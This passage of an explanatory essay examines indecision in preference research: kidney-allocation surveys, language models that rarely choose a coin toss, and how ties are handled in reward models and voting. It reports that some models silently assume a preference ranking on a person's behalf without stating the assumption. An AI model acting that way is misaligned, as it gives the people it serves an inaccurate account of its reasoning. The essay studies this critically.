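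Dropping undecided answers biases the sample and wastes questions. The remaining answers all come from lopsided comparisons, so even an unlimited number of them may not lead to the right weights. The algorithm looks for the most revealing comparisons, many of which the person can't answer. Discarding her reply leaves its estimate unchanged, so it has no basis for choosing a different comparison. With thresholds of 0.6, the algorithm's error after 100 questions was still 0.62, compared with 0.012 when it used the undecided answers.

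Two versions of the algorithm learned almost equally fast, one from separate reports of conflict and indifference and the other from a single "undecided" answer for both. This is probably because the two patients being compared usually reveal which kind of indecision it is. If one patient is better on every feature that differs, the respondent's reasons can't be in conflict, so "undecided" must mean that the difference doesn't matter much to her. If the patients differ greatly in opposite directions, the respondent is probably torn. The algorithm already has the patients' features and a rough estimate of the respondent's weights, so separate answers add little information. A hospital might still want the distinction, because a patient who loses a coin toss between two nearly identical cases is in a different position from one who loses when both patients have strong but conflicting claims.

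### Where the simulations may flatter the extra button

Nobody in these simulations presses "undecided" to save effort, but Flanigan and Si mention that real people might. Suppose the woman in the table is tired and presses "undecided" on the easy comparison in the first row, 24 more years of life against 2 more years of waiting. Taken literally, her answer means that years of life have a weight between 0.13 and 0.29, when the true figure is 0.6. The algorithm allows for some noise, so one such answer wouldn't ruin the estimate, but doing this often would. Costa-Gomes and colleagues charged their participants a small amount for deferring a choice, and a moral survey might need a similar deterrent.

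People also press such a button for reasons that the model leaves out, because in the model indecision depends only on a person's reasons for and against the two options. The interviewee who wanted a computer to take away the guilt might have pressed the button for any pair of patients, however one-sided the choice.

Flanigan and Si also warn that the gains may be much smaller when an algorithm doesn't choose the questions. Most questions in the kidney surveys were random pairs, which may produce few undecided answers or uninformative ones.

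Another advantage comes from the way they add noise. In their model, noise can turn a decision into a report of conflict or the reverse, but a person always reports indifference exactly when r is below the threshold. Suppose two patients differ only in how long they have waited. With the threshold at 0.25, the woman in the table is indifferent to a difference of four years but not to one of six. Those two answers put the weight she gives to waiting between 0.33 and 0.50, and a few more could narrow that range almost as far as anyone liked. Flanigan and Si showed that the algorithm learned almost as fast when it had to work out the thresholds, and that it still worked when it didn't know the form of the noise. But the simulated people always knew exactly when they were indifferent, and a real person would be vague about where she starts to care. An error of 0.014 is therefore probably a best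 case, though undecided answers would still limit the weights from both sides if people were unsure where that threshold lay.

The simulations also assume that each feature counts separately and in proportion to its size. Half of Keswani and colleagues' interviewees didn't treat features that way. One saw no real difference between having one dependent and having two, since a child would lose a parent either way. Others ignored small differences, or cared about dependents only if they were young. An algorithm that assumes simple weights could misclassify any of these habits as indecision or noise.

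### Priorities that no single comparison reveals

The simulations also leave out priorities that concern a whole rule, like the wish for equal treatment in the Moral Machine. Flanigan and Si show that missing one can lead to much worse decisions. Suppose a woman is helping to decide whether each of two equally useful food parcels should go to her sister's household or a neighbour's. She puts nine-tenths of her weight on making sure that neither household goes without, and one-tenth on helping her family. For the first parcel, equality favours whichever household isn't getting the second. If she is asked about the first parcel alone, she doesn't know where the second will go, so the equality reasons cancel out and her slight preference for her family decides her answer. The same happens with the second parcel. An algorithm that learns from her answers will give both parcels to her sister,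 which by her own weights is worth 0.10, while giving one to each household is worth 0.95.

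## Language models given the kidney questions

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models to simulate respondents instead. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns from huge amounts of text how to write answers. Hospitals are also starting to use these models in clinical work. In both uses, it matters whether a model reproduces people's indecision as well as their choices.

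Suppose 100 people consider two kidney patients, and 35 would name A, 5 would name B and 60 would toss a coin. If a hospital picked one of these people at random to decide, B would have a 35% chance of getting the kidney (5% plus half of 60%). If a model that always names A decided instead, B would have no chance. Researchers who used the model in place of respondents would get forced-choice answers even though they had offered a coin toss as an option. A doctor who asked it for advice would see a firm recommendation where most people would toss a coin.

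### Sixty runs through fourteen pairs

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first posted in June 2025 and revised in 2026, John Dickerson, Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce tested nine models released in 2024 or early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro), DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

The questions were 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' survey. In nine pairs, the patients differ in only one respect (age, drinks per day or number of dependents). In the other five, they differ in more than one. For example, one pair is a 55-year-old who has two dependents and two drinks a day, and an 18-year-old who has no dependents and doesn't drink. Each model went through the list 60 times, with its earlier answers visible to it.

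When people had to name a patient, 17% of their answers went against the majority. For eight of the models, Dickerson and colleagues report that between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers went against its own usual choice.

This compares one model, run 60 times, with many different people. Boerstler and colleagues found that a single person is also fairly consistent when asked the same questions again, so part of the gap comes from comparing one respondent with many. Dickerson and colleagues answer that a hospital would query the same system repeatedly, so its answers should vary as people's do. That is a fair requirement for a model meant to represent a population, though a model could also meet it by reporting the percentage of people who would give each answer.

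Even consistent answers could depend on which patient was described first. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 pairs and GPT-4o in one, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never switched. In every reversal, the two patients had different numbers of dependents.

Dickerson and colleagues also report that most models reversed their choice on two particular pairs after a change in temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The reversals may be due to a labelling error. Oddly, the answers at temperatures of 0 and 2 agree with each other but contradict those at 1, and swapping the two rows of results removes the reversal for six of the nine models.

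### Offering the coin

The researchers then added "Flip a coin" as a third answer. People in the kidney survey chose it for about three pairs in ten, but the models hardly ever did. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 never chose it at either low or high temperatures. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it almost every time at the highest temperature, but they often produced gibberish at that setting, so these choices are weak evidence of indecision.

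There was one exception. When each question was asked without the earlier ones in view, Gemini 1.5 Pro always tossed the coin for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so for one. When they had to choose a patient, all three models had given the kidney to the lighter drinker at least 98% of the time in every such pair. People in the kidney survey did much the same when two patients differed by a single drink, though only a little over half of them might toss a coin where these models always did. So a model, like a person, can treat a difference as decisive when it has to choose a patient and as too small to matter when it doesn't.

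Because the models may have been avoiding the coin itself, as most of Keren and Teigen's students did, Dickerson and colleagues tried four other wordings for the third answer: that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that the respondent needed more information. They still describe indecision as nearly absent from the models' answers, and they see a systematic bias towards settled judgments even when a question explicitly allows for indecision.

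The last wording complicates the comparison with people. Age, drinks and dependents are very little information for a life-or-death decision, and a doctor would be sensible to ask for more. A model that gave this response every time would match the survey's participants poorly, but it would not necessarily give bad advice.

### Training on people's answers

Dickerson and colleagues next tried to teach indecision to four smaller models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the desired answers. The examples came from the second kidney study, in which each person judged forty pairs. The researchers trained the models on the first thirty answers from each of 132 people, 3,960 in total, and tested them on the last ten. They did this separately for the people who could toss a coin and those who couldn't. The table shows the percentage of test answers each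 model predicted correctly.

| Model | Forced, before | Forced, after | With a coin, before | With a coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | – | 77 | – | 67 |
| Decision tree | – | 78 | – | 64 |

Before training, none of the four models ever chose the coin toss, so they got every undecided answer wrong. Afterwards they chose it fairly often, and the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 45% to 66%. This was a big improvement, but a small neural network trained only on these answers did just as well. Anything the language model had learned about morality in its earlier training gave it no visible advantage here.

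Fine-tuning requires access to a model's internal weights, which most users don't have. A simpler method is to include a person's past answers in the prompt. Dickerson and colleagues gave eight of the larger models twenty answers from one person and asked them to predict that person's other twenty. When a coin flip was one of the options, the past answers raised average accuracy only from 46.5% to 47.8%. A decision tree fitted to the same twenty answers reached 71%, and a small neural network reached 76%. The answers evidently contained enough information for much better predictions, but the language models made little use of it.

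### The right number of tosses for the wrong patients

The accuracy figures don't show how poorly the fine-tuned models predicted indecision. Over 60% of their undecided answers were for pairs where the person had made a choice, and the models missed over 75% of the pairs where the person was undecided.

A model can be undecided as often as a person is, but on different pairs of patients. Suppose a woman tosses a coin for 30 of 100 pairs, and a model tosses a coin for 30 pairs picked at random. Only about 9 of those pairs will be the same as hers. The model will toss a coin for about 21 pairs that she decided, and name a patient in about 21 pairs where she couldn't.

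This could be worse for patients than not having the option to toss a coin. A hospital that followed the model would toss a coin when one patient had a much stronger claim, and would give the kidney outright to one of two patients when people could not decide between them. A researcher who checked only the overall percentage of coin tosses would miss this problem.

If people in the second kidney study tossed the coin about as often as in the first, the fine-tuned models' errors are close to those of answers scattered at random. The models may not be quite as bad as this suggests, because the questions didn't identify the person whose answer was being predicted, and people differ a lot in how readily they toss a coin. If half of all people would toss for a certain pair, no model can predict from the pair alone whether a particular person would. That probably explains part of the difference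 between the neural network fitted to everyone at once, which got 67% right, and the networks fitted to one person each, which got 76%.

A fairer test would use the 14 fixed pairs, which dozens of people answered with the option of flipping a coin. If 56% of people flipped for one pair and 15% for another, a well-calibrated model should flip much more often for the first. The random pairs in the second study don't allow this check because too few people saw each one.

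### Completing somebody else's preferences

The only standard for judging a model's answers to the kidney questions is what people answered. Researchers can also ask a model about preferences when the information given provably leaves the answer open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026), which shares two authors with the kidney paper, did this with somewhat newer models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120b.

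In one task, the model was given a person's ranking of 50 items and had to predict which of two bundles she would prefer. Suppose she ranked just four items, with apples first, then bananas, cherries and dates. The ranking alone doesn't show whether she would prefer an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry, because the first bundle contains her favourite and the second avoids her least favourite.

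The models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, doing so for 80 to 100% of such pairs in the main tests. They still chose it when it held only that item and the other bundle held about twenty. They rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues rescored one set of answers to give credit for a stated assumption, no model's accuracy rose by more than 17 percentage points. Keswani and colleagues' interviewees used a similar rule when they settled a hard choice by one prominent feature, but they were making their own choices, while the models were attributing a preference to somebody who had never expressed it.

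In another task, the models received a list of comparisons, such as "a over b" and "b over c", and a question about two items. The list determines the answer if a chain of comparisons links the two items, and otherwise leaves it open. With 150 comparisons among 100 items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recognised an open pair when it could answer freely. In some responses, Claude or Gemini assumed the user had made a typo, or counted how many other items each of the two beat.

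Hosseini and colleagues then made the question multiple choice, with "not enough information to decide" as an option. All four models became almost perfect on the open pairs. But on pairs that a long chain did settle, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%, because it chose the new option on questions it had previously answered correctly. The extra option made "undecided" answers more common but not better targeted, as fine-tuning had done with the kidney patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the settled pairs stayed at 100%.

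Taking an "uncertain" answer away also had an uneven effect. In a third task, a person's ranking contained a tie that straddled the cut-off for, say, her top ten, and the question was whether one of the tied items belonged in it. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63% of the time and "yes" 37%. When it first had to list the top items and could then answer only "yes" or "no", it answered "yes" 90% of the time. An analyst who had split the uncertain answers evenly would have predicted about 69%. (The request for a list may account for some of the change.)

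When the models could write and run programs, they built the assumption into the program and got every open question about bundles wrong. Neither examples nor an instruction to make no assumptions reliably fixed the problem. Hosseini and colleagues attribute these errors to training on problems that always have a solution, which is plausible, but they didn't train any models to test it. How developers treat ties in the human ratings used for training could also matter.

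These results are about missing information, which is only one cause of indecision, so they don't explain why a model chooses a kidney patient. They are more worrying for anyone who wants a model to act on a person's behalf. If the graduate with two job offers tells a model all her preferences but hasn't ranked law against the clarinet, the model may well assume a ranking and not tell her.

### Whether newer models are less decisive

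The few tests of later models on moral questions suggest that they are, if anything, more decisive. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang leader when nothing else will save his hostages. The dilemmas came from a set that researchers built in 2023 to be ambiguous, and the models of that time were often split between the two actions. For most companies, newer models more strongly favored following the moral rule, which in this example forbids killing. The newest models included GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all tested in November 2025.

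The dilemmas offered only two actions, so a model could not report that it was undecided. The results show that repeated answers have become less evenly split, and some of that may reflect companies training their models to respect rules. A model typically became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a rule when the story spelled out the benefits of doing so, described the victims' distress or made the victims relatives.

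It isn't clear whether models become more decisive when they reason at length before answering. Junchen Ding and colleagues report in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) that prompting models to reason explicitly often made them more decisive on trolley problems. Sauter and Schirmer switched on some models' built-in reasoning as a check, and their results changed only marginally.

None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the spring of 2025, was the newest model that Dickerson and colleagues offered a coin flip in the 14 kidney questions. Repeating the test would take only 840 short answers from each current model.

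## Ties in comparisons of chatbot answers

Language models may be decisive partly because of how they are trained. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, then train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Most of the resulting datasets contain no ties, because raters had to pick a winner.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. A user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer is "What kind of running are you interested in?" and the other is "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records the first as better. It is hard to see why, and ten models trained on the dataset gave the two answers almost the same score on average.

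### From choices to scores

Those ten were reward models, programs that learn to score the quality of an answer. Training usually assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, with the scores as utilities. It adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so it raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, including in the running example. The developer then trains the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

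A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it since DPO training began, and applies the same formula to the difference between two answers' scores.

Developers often remove close pairs before training. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers (quoted in Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). The developers of Qwen2 sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the best and the worst, as ranked by a reward model.

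Drago and colleagues report that in 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues split a judgment of "equally good" between the two options but threw out pairs that people couldn't compare.

### Two formulas for a tie

Public arenas are websites where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The best known, Chatbot Arena, has let visitors choose "tie" or "both are bad" instead of picking the better answer. A visitor who chooses "tie" may think the answers are equally good, while one who chooses "both are bad" is complaining about their quality and may still think one is worse. The two standard statistical formulas for ties, which predate chatbots, represent only how close the two options are.

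Both formulas use the strength of an answer, s = exp(r), where r is its score. Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967:

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + θ s_j)

P(j wins) has the same form with i and j swapped, and a tie gets the remaining probability. Davidson proposed the second in 1970:

P(i wins) = s_i / (s_i + s_j + ν √(s_i s_j))

P(tie) = ν √(s_i s_j) / (s_i + s_j + ν √(s_i s_j))

The parameters θ (theta) and ν (nu) represent how readily people declare a tie. When θ = 1 or ν = 0, nobody declares a tie, and the corresponding formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

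Rao and Kupper imagined a judge who can't detect small differences. She perceives the gap in score with some random error and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a threshold equal to the logarithm of θ. Davidson started from the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that the odds of one option beating another should depend only on their strengths. He added that the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities.

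In the table, θ is 3 and ν is 2, so equally good answers tie half the time in both models. Percentages are rounded.

| Gap in score | Model | Better answer wins | Worse answer wins | Tie | Better answer's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either | 25% | 25% | 50% | (equal) 50% |
| 1 | Rao-Kupper | 48% | 11% | 42% | 81% |
| 1 | Davidson | 39% | 14% | 47% | 73% |
| 3 | Rao-Kupper | 87% | 2% | 11% | 98% |
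| 3 | Davidson | 67% | 3% | 30% | 95% |

The last column shows the shares after an analyst drops the ties. Under Davidson's model, these are the Bradley-Terry values for gaps of 1 and 3, so dropping ties does not distort the estimated gap. Under Rao and Kupper's model, dropping ties makes a gap of 1 look like 1.47, because the threshold turns many of the worse answer's narrow wins into ties.

Splitting the ties has the opposite effect. If each side gets half of them, a gap of 1 looks like 0.77 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.50 under Davidson's. (When ν is 2, splitting exactly halves every gap in Davidson's model.) *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* accepts half-wins as a practical way to estimate how strong the competitors are, but not to estimate the probability of each result. The halved gap may not matter to a developer who only wants the order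 of two answers, but it should matter to one who wants to know how often users will prefer the better answer.

### The same formula in the kidney survey

Davidson's model is also one of the five models of indecision from the kidney survey. The following is a derivation from the formulas and not a result reported in a paper. In Min-delta, a person tosses a coin when two patients are close in value. Write d for the difference u_i − u_j and L for the threshold. With the survey's noise, the probability of naming patient i is

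P(i) = e^d / (e^d + e^(−d) + e^L)

Multiplying the top and bottom by e^(u_i + u_j) gives

P(i) = e^(2u_i) / (e^(2u_i) + e^(2u_j) + e^L · e^(u_i + u_j))

This is Davidson's formula with strengths of e^(2u) and a tie parameter ν of e^L, since the square root of s_i s_j is then e^(u_i + u_j). In the earlier example, where the patients were worth 2 and 1.5 and the threshold was 1, Davidson's strengths are 54.6 and 20.1 and ν is 2.72. The probability of a tie is then 55%, the same as that of the coin toss in Min-delta.

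Min-delta has a threshold for closeness, as Rao and Kupper's model does, but the noise enters at a different point. In Rao and Kupper's model, the judge perceives a noisy gap and then compares it with her threshold. In Min-delta, each of the judge's three possible answers, including the coin toss, gets its own noise, and the highest total wins.

The difference matters when a survey removes the option to flip a coin. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge who must choose can still go by the small difference she perceived, so her forced answers follow ordinary Bradley-Terry. The majority's share should then be lower than when coin flips are dropped and higher than when they are split evenly. The first kidney study shows this pattern. With the gap and threshold set to match the 83% who chose the majority patient when forced and the 30% of answers that were coin flips, the model predicts a share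 of about 90% with the flips dropped and 78% with them split. The actual figures were 89% and 77%. Min-delta needs an extra parameter for how people resolve their indecision to predict a forced share between those two. This calculation is only a rough check because it treats fifteen different questions as one, but the kidney researchers should have tested Rao and Kupper's model too.

### When both answers are bad

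Both formulas use only the difference in score, so two excellent answers are as likely to tie as two terrible ones. This makes the formulas a poor fit for "both are bad".

*EmoPrefer* (2025) ranks language models with a formula that behaves differently, although it treats the third outcome as an ordinary tie. It gives a tie a fixed weight β:

P(tie) = β / (s_i + s_j + β)

If β is 1, the probability of a tie is one in three when both strengths are 1, one in nine when both are 4, and two in three when both are a quarter. This model has the same form as Min-U, the kidney model in which people toss a coin because neither patient is good enough, with strengths of e^u and β equal to e^L. So the arena's "tie" button corresponds roughly to the kidney model Min-delta, and its "both are bad" button to Min-U.

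"Both are bad" could also help developers learn whether either answer is good, which they can't learn from any number of strict choices. Adding 10 to every score in a Bradley-Terry model changes none of its predictions, so the scores show only which answer is better. The fixed weight gives them a reference point. An analyst who counts "both are bad" as a tie loses that information and may conclude that two chatbots do a task equally well when neither can do it.

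(The resemblance to Min-U has limits. Flanigan and Si describe Min-U as close to their own notion of indifference, in which a person has little reason to care either way. Someone who gets two bad answers to a medical question may care a great deal.)

The question can also produce a tie. If a visitor asks for the capital of France, a strong chatbot and a weak one will both say Paris. A formula with one tie parameter for all questions will treat this tie as evidence that the two chatbots are close in quality, when it may show only that the question was easy.

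Lee (2026) reports in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* that ties are concentrated where neither chatbot wins much more often than the other. Both standard formulas predict this, and it suggests that visitors often press "tie" because the answers are about equally good. But easy questions could also explain the pattern, since they would both add ties and make it harder for one chatbot to pull ahead. One could test this by giving the same questions to a closely matched pair of chatbots and to a badly matched pair. If easy questions produce about as many ties in the second pair as in the first, those ties are weak evidence of which chatbots are equally good.

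### What a reward model loses without ties

Liu and colleagues consider people who follow Rao and Kupper's model but answer a survey that doesn't allow ties. They assume that people who would have declared a tie pick at random. Forced choices are then equivalent to split ties, and an ordinary reward model will underestimate every gap, however much data it has. They prove that the error is at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.51 when θ is 3. An error of that size can be a large part of the gap, since 83.6% of the gaps in the Anthropic dataset lie between −0.6 and 2.94, as estimated with the ten reward models.

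This result depends on raters picking at random. If they instead go by the slight difference they perceive, as Rao and Kupper's account would suggest, forced answers follow Bradley-Terry and need no correction. The kidney survey supports something closer to this second assumption, because undecided people there leaned towards the majority patient when forced to choose. However, people rating chatbots may be less careful than people choosing who gets a kidney.

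Liu and colleagues nevertheless tried correcting for the error while training with DPO on the Anthropic data. With a very small language model, the share of test pairs in which it scored the chosen answer higher rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with θ at 5. With a larger model, two other language models acted as judges, and the corrected version won 55.8% and 53.7% of the comparisons that had a winner. (The judges could also answer "Neither" or "Both", but those answers were left out of the win rates.)

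The best value of θ, 5, is suspiciously high. At that value, the model predicts that equally good answers tie two times in three, and that answers whose scores differ by 1 still tie more than half the time. But when Liu and colleagues asked the two judges which pairs in the dataset were equally good, one found 847 ties (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2%) among more than 160,000 pairs. The judges may have been too strict, but the correction may also have helped for a reason unrelated to ties, such as changing how hard the training pushes the two scores apart.

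Liu and colleagues then trained on the labelled ties directly. They compared ordinary DPO, which treated every pair as a win, with a version that used Rao and Kupper's formula for the ties. Because ties were rare, they built smaller datasets with different proportions of ties. The Rao-Kupper version did better the more ties a dataset contained, and its advantage was clearest when the dataset contained only ties.

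That last result is a good reason not to record ties as wins, but it doesn't show that a chatbot learns anything useful from ties. DPO scores an answer by how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point, so all the gaps are zero at the beginning, which is also where the probability of a tie is highest. If training starts from the original chatbot, as it normally does, training on ties alone should therefore leave it unchanged. In that case, the comparison shows that an untrained chatbot beat one that had learned from arbitrary or nearly arbitrary preferences. Liu and colleagues had no ties labelled by people, which they name as their main limitation.

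### The same quality with less drift

Chen and colleagues tested ties in translation and summarisation. For Chinese to English, they had a language model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, they used an earlier round of DPO to find the closest pair for each prompt. This gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the data.

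Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better answer as the winner, made the results worse, which supports the developers who discard such pairs. Labelling the pairs as ties and using Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula kept translation quality about as high as training on clear pairs alone, and changed the original model's behaviour less. A developer may want that smaller change if the original model has other abilities worth keeping.

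The models also learned from ties to recognise close pairs. The table shows how often three versions correctly classified new pairs as clear or tied under Rao and Kupper's formula, with the weakest of three penalties for drift.

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Tied pairs correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 60% |
| Ties added as wins | 72% | 62% | 67% |
| Ties added as ties | 75% | 72% | 73% |

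When the model was trained only on clear pairs, nothing in its training pushed it to give similar translations similar scores. It usually gave one of them a probability of winning near 100%, though the automatic measure rated them almost equally good. This resembles the language models in the kidney survey, which nearly always named a patient when many people would have tossed a coin. Chen and colleagues didn't study moral questions, so the resemblance doesn't prove a common cause. To test for one, researchers could train two copies of a chatbot on human ratings, one with the ties and one without, and give both the kidney questions.

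Chen and colleagues' ties came from automatic scores, so their experiments show what DPO can do with pairs that are close by construction. A human rater might press "tie" because she didn't understand the question. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (2024) uses Rao and Kupper's formula for a similar kind of tie. Its judges compare two districts by their rates of honour-based abuse and declare a tie when they can't tell which rate is higher. The rates may still be very different, and pushing the districts' scores together would then be a mistake.

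### Separating "equal" from "can't compare"

A rater may also be torn between two answers. Suppose a user asks how much of a medicine to take. One answer gives a precise dose, and the other is vaguer but warns about a dangerous interaction. If the rater thinks the first is much more helpful and the second much safer, a model with one score per answer can represent her indecision only by giving the two answers similar scores.

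Drago and colleagues extend Bradley-Terry to several goals by giving each option a separate score for each goal. Their model assigns a number to each of the four possible responses and turns the four numbers into probabilities with the softmax formula from the kidney survey. For two goals, let a be the first option's lead on one goal and b its lead on the other, where a negative lead means the option is behind.

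- First option: (a + b)/2
- Second option: −(a + b)/2
- Equivalent: α, a constant
- Incomparable: γ × |a − b|/√2 + β, where γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict

The table uses the constants from their experiment, with α at 1, β at 0 and γ at 0.5.

| Lead on helpfulness | Lead on safety | First | Second | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
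| 4 | −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| 5 | −4 | 6% | 2% | 9% | 83% |
| 4 | 4 | 94% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 8 | 0 | 74% | 0% | 4% | 23% |

In the first two rows, the leads add up to zero, so Bradley-Terry would predict an even split in both, whereas the new model predicts different responses for the two rows. The third row is a small-improvement test, in which the first option has become a little more helpful. "Incomparable" is still by far the most likely response, as Chang or Raz would expect of the graduate choosing between two careers. With only one goal and no "incomparable" response, the new model becomes Davidson's.

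In the last row, the first option is far more helpful and equally safe, but nearly a quarter of responses are still "incomparable". This weakness arises because the formula measures how unequal the leads are but not whether they point in opposite directions. If γ is too high, a person would call such a pair incomparable more often than she would choose the better option. If γ is too low, she would fail to report real conflicts when there are three or more goals. Drago and colleagues show that a suitable value exists for two or three goals but not for four or more.

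The model also can't always recover what a person cares about. With two goals, it can learn the scores for each goal, but not which goal is which or a factor in how strongly they differ. With three or more, many different sets of goals predict the same responses. The model can still learn the sum over the goals, but a developer who wanted a separate safety score could get one that partly measured something else.

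The only experiment involved no chatbots or people. A simulated expert compared routes across a grid of 25 squares and answered according to the model itself. With 5,000 comparisons and two goals, the program recovered the reward for reaching a target almost exactly. When the expert also wanted to avoid obstacles, the program wrongly included part of the penalty for going near them in the scores for the other two goals.

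Fitting the model is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that once "incomparable" behaves as one would want, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so a search can settle on a solution that is only locally best. Their guarantee for such solutions weakens as people give more "incomparable" responses. The model is therefore least dependable for the conflicts it was designed to represent, although they give a method that avoids the problem when there are two goals.

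### When to throw ties away

Lee asks whether people prefer one chatbot to another, and for that question he has a sound reason to discard all ties. A tie doesn't show which chatbot people prefer. If two chatbots are almost equally good, ties will be about as common whichever is slightly better.

Lee's own results show how many votes it takes to detect a preference. If p is the true share of decisive votes for one chatbot, about 2.63/(p − 0.5)² decisive votes give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A share of 60% requires 263 decisive votes, and a share of 56% requires 731. Of the pairs in Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6% had a share between 40% and 60%. Failing to find a winner in such a pair often means there were too few votes, not that the chatbots are equal.

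Lee calls leaving out ties the best case, because including them can only lower the information per judgment. This is true if one counts only decisive votes, but visitors who declare a tie also have to read the answers. If 30% of visitors declare a tie, collecting 731 decisive votes requires about 1,044 visitors.

Ties also carry information about how much better one answer is than the other. In Davidson's model with ν = 2, dropping ties loses none of the information about this gap when its true size is close to zero, 11% when it is 1, and 57% when it is 3. These figures assume that the analyst already knows how readily people declare ties. When the gap is large, the rarity of ties is strong evidence that one answer is much better.

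Discarding ties is unsound when the question is how much difference users will notice. Suppose one chatbot beats another by 60 votes to 40 with no ties, and a second pair splits 6 to 4 with 90 ties. Once the ties are discarded, the winner's share is 60% in both cases. But a company deciding whether to pay for the better chatbot would want to know that most users in the second case saw no difference.

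With more than two chatbots, dropping undecided answers and splitting them can produce different winners. The two methods always produced the same winner in the sixteen-voter example because it had only two options. Suppose chatbots X and Y have each been compared 100 times with a third, Z, but never with each other.

| | Wins against Z | Losses | Ties | Share with ties dropped | Share with ties split |
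|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 28 | 12 | 60 | 70% | 58% |
| Y | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

X ranks above Y if the analyst drops the ties, and below it if she splits them. Which ranking is better depends on why people declared ties. If X happened to get easy questions that any chatbot could answer, its ties are weak evidence about its quality, and dropping them makes sense. If the questions were similar and users found X no better than Z most of the time, dropping the ties makes X look better than it is. Asking all three chatbots the same questions would help show which explanation is right.

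Whether a developer can discard ties in training depends on how they use the reward model's scores. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to put answers in the right order. That is enough if the chatbot writes ten answers and the reward model picks the best. On this view, a developer can discard ties as long as the model can still learn the right order from the clear pairs.

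When the developer uses the scores to train the chatbot, the size of the gaps also matters, because training weighs them against the penalty for drift. With a penalty weight of 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 7.4. If the reward model has learned a gap of only 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 2.7. If every gap had shrunk by half, as in the Davidson example, the developer could compensate by halving the penalty weight. Under Rao and Kupper's model, splitting ties shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than big ones, so no single change to the penalty weight would correct them all.

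## An election with undecided voters

A voter who ranks several options is rarely undecided about all of them. She may be unable to choose between two but sure that both are better than a third. An organiser who treats her whole ballot as undecided ignores the preferences she does have.

Suppose six people choose among three options, a, b and c, by Borda count. Each ballot gives 2 points to its first option, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Three voters rank the options c, a, b, and one ranks them a, b, c. The other two put a and b above c but can't decide between a and b.

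If the organiser drops the two incomplete ballots, c wins with 6 points, against 5 for a and 1 for b. But both dropped voters had ranked c last. If he keeps their ballots, the totals depend on how those two voters would rank a and b.

| The two undecided voters | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put a first | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| One puts a first, the other b | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Both put b first | 7 | 5 | 6 |

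Option a wins in every row, so the organiser can declare it the winner without asking the two undecided voters anything else. This differs from the earlier example with sixteen voters and two options, where the leanings of the undecided could change the result.

### Possible and necessary winners

Konczak and Lang named these ideas in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences* (2005). A completion fills every gap in the ballots without changing anything the voters said. A necessary winner wins in every completion, and a possible winner wins in at least one. In the example, a is a necessary winner, and b and c are not possible winners. An interviewer can stop asking questions once the possible winners and the necessary winners are the same.

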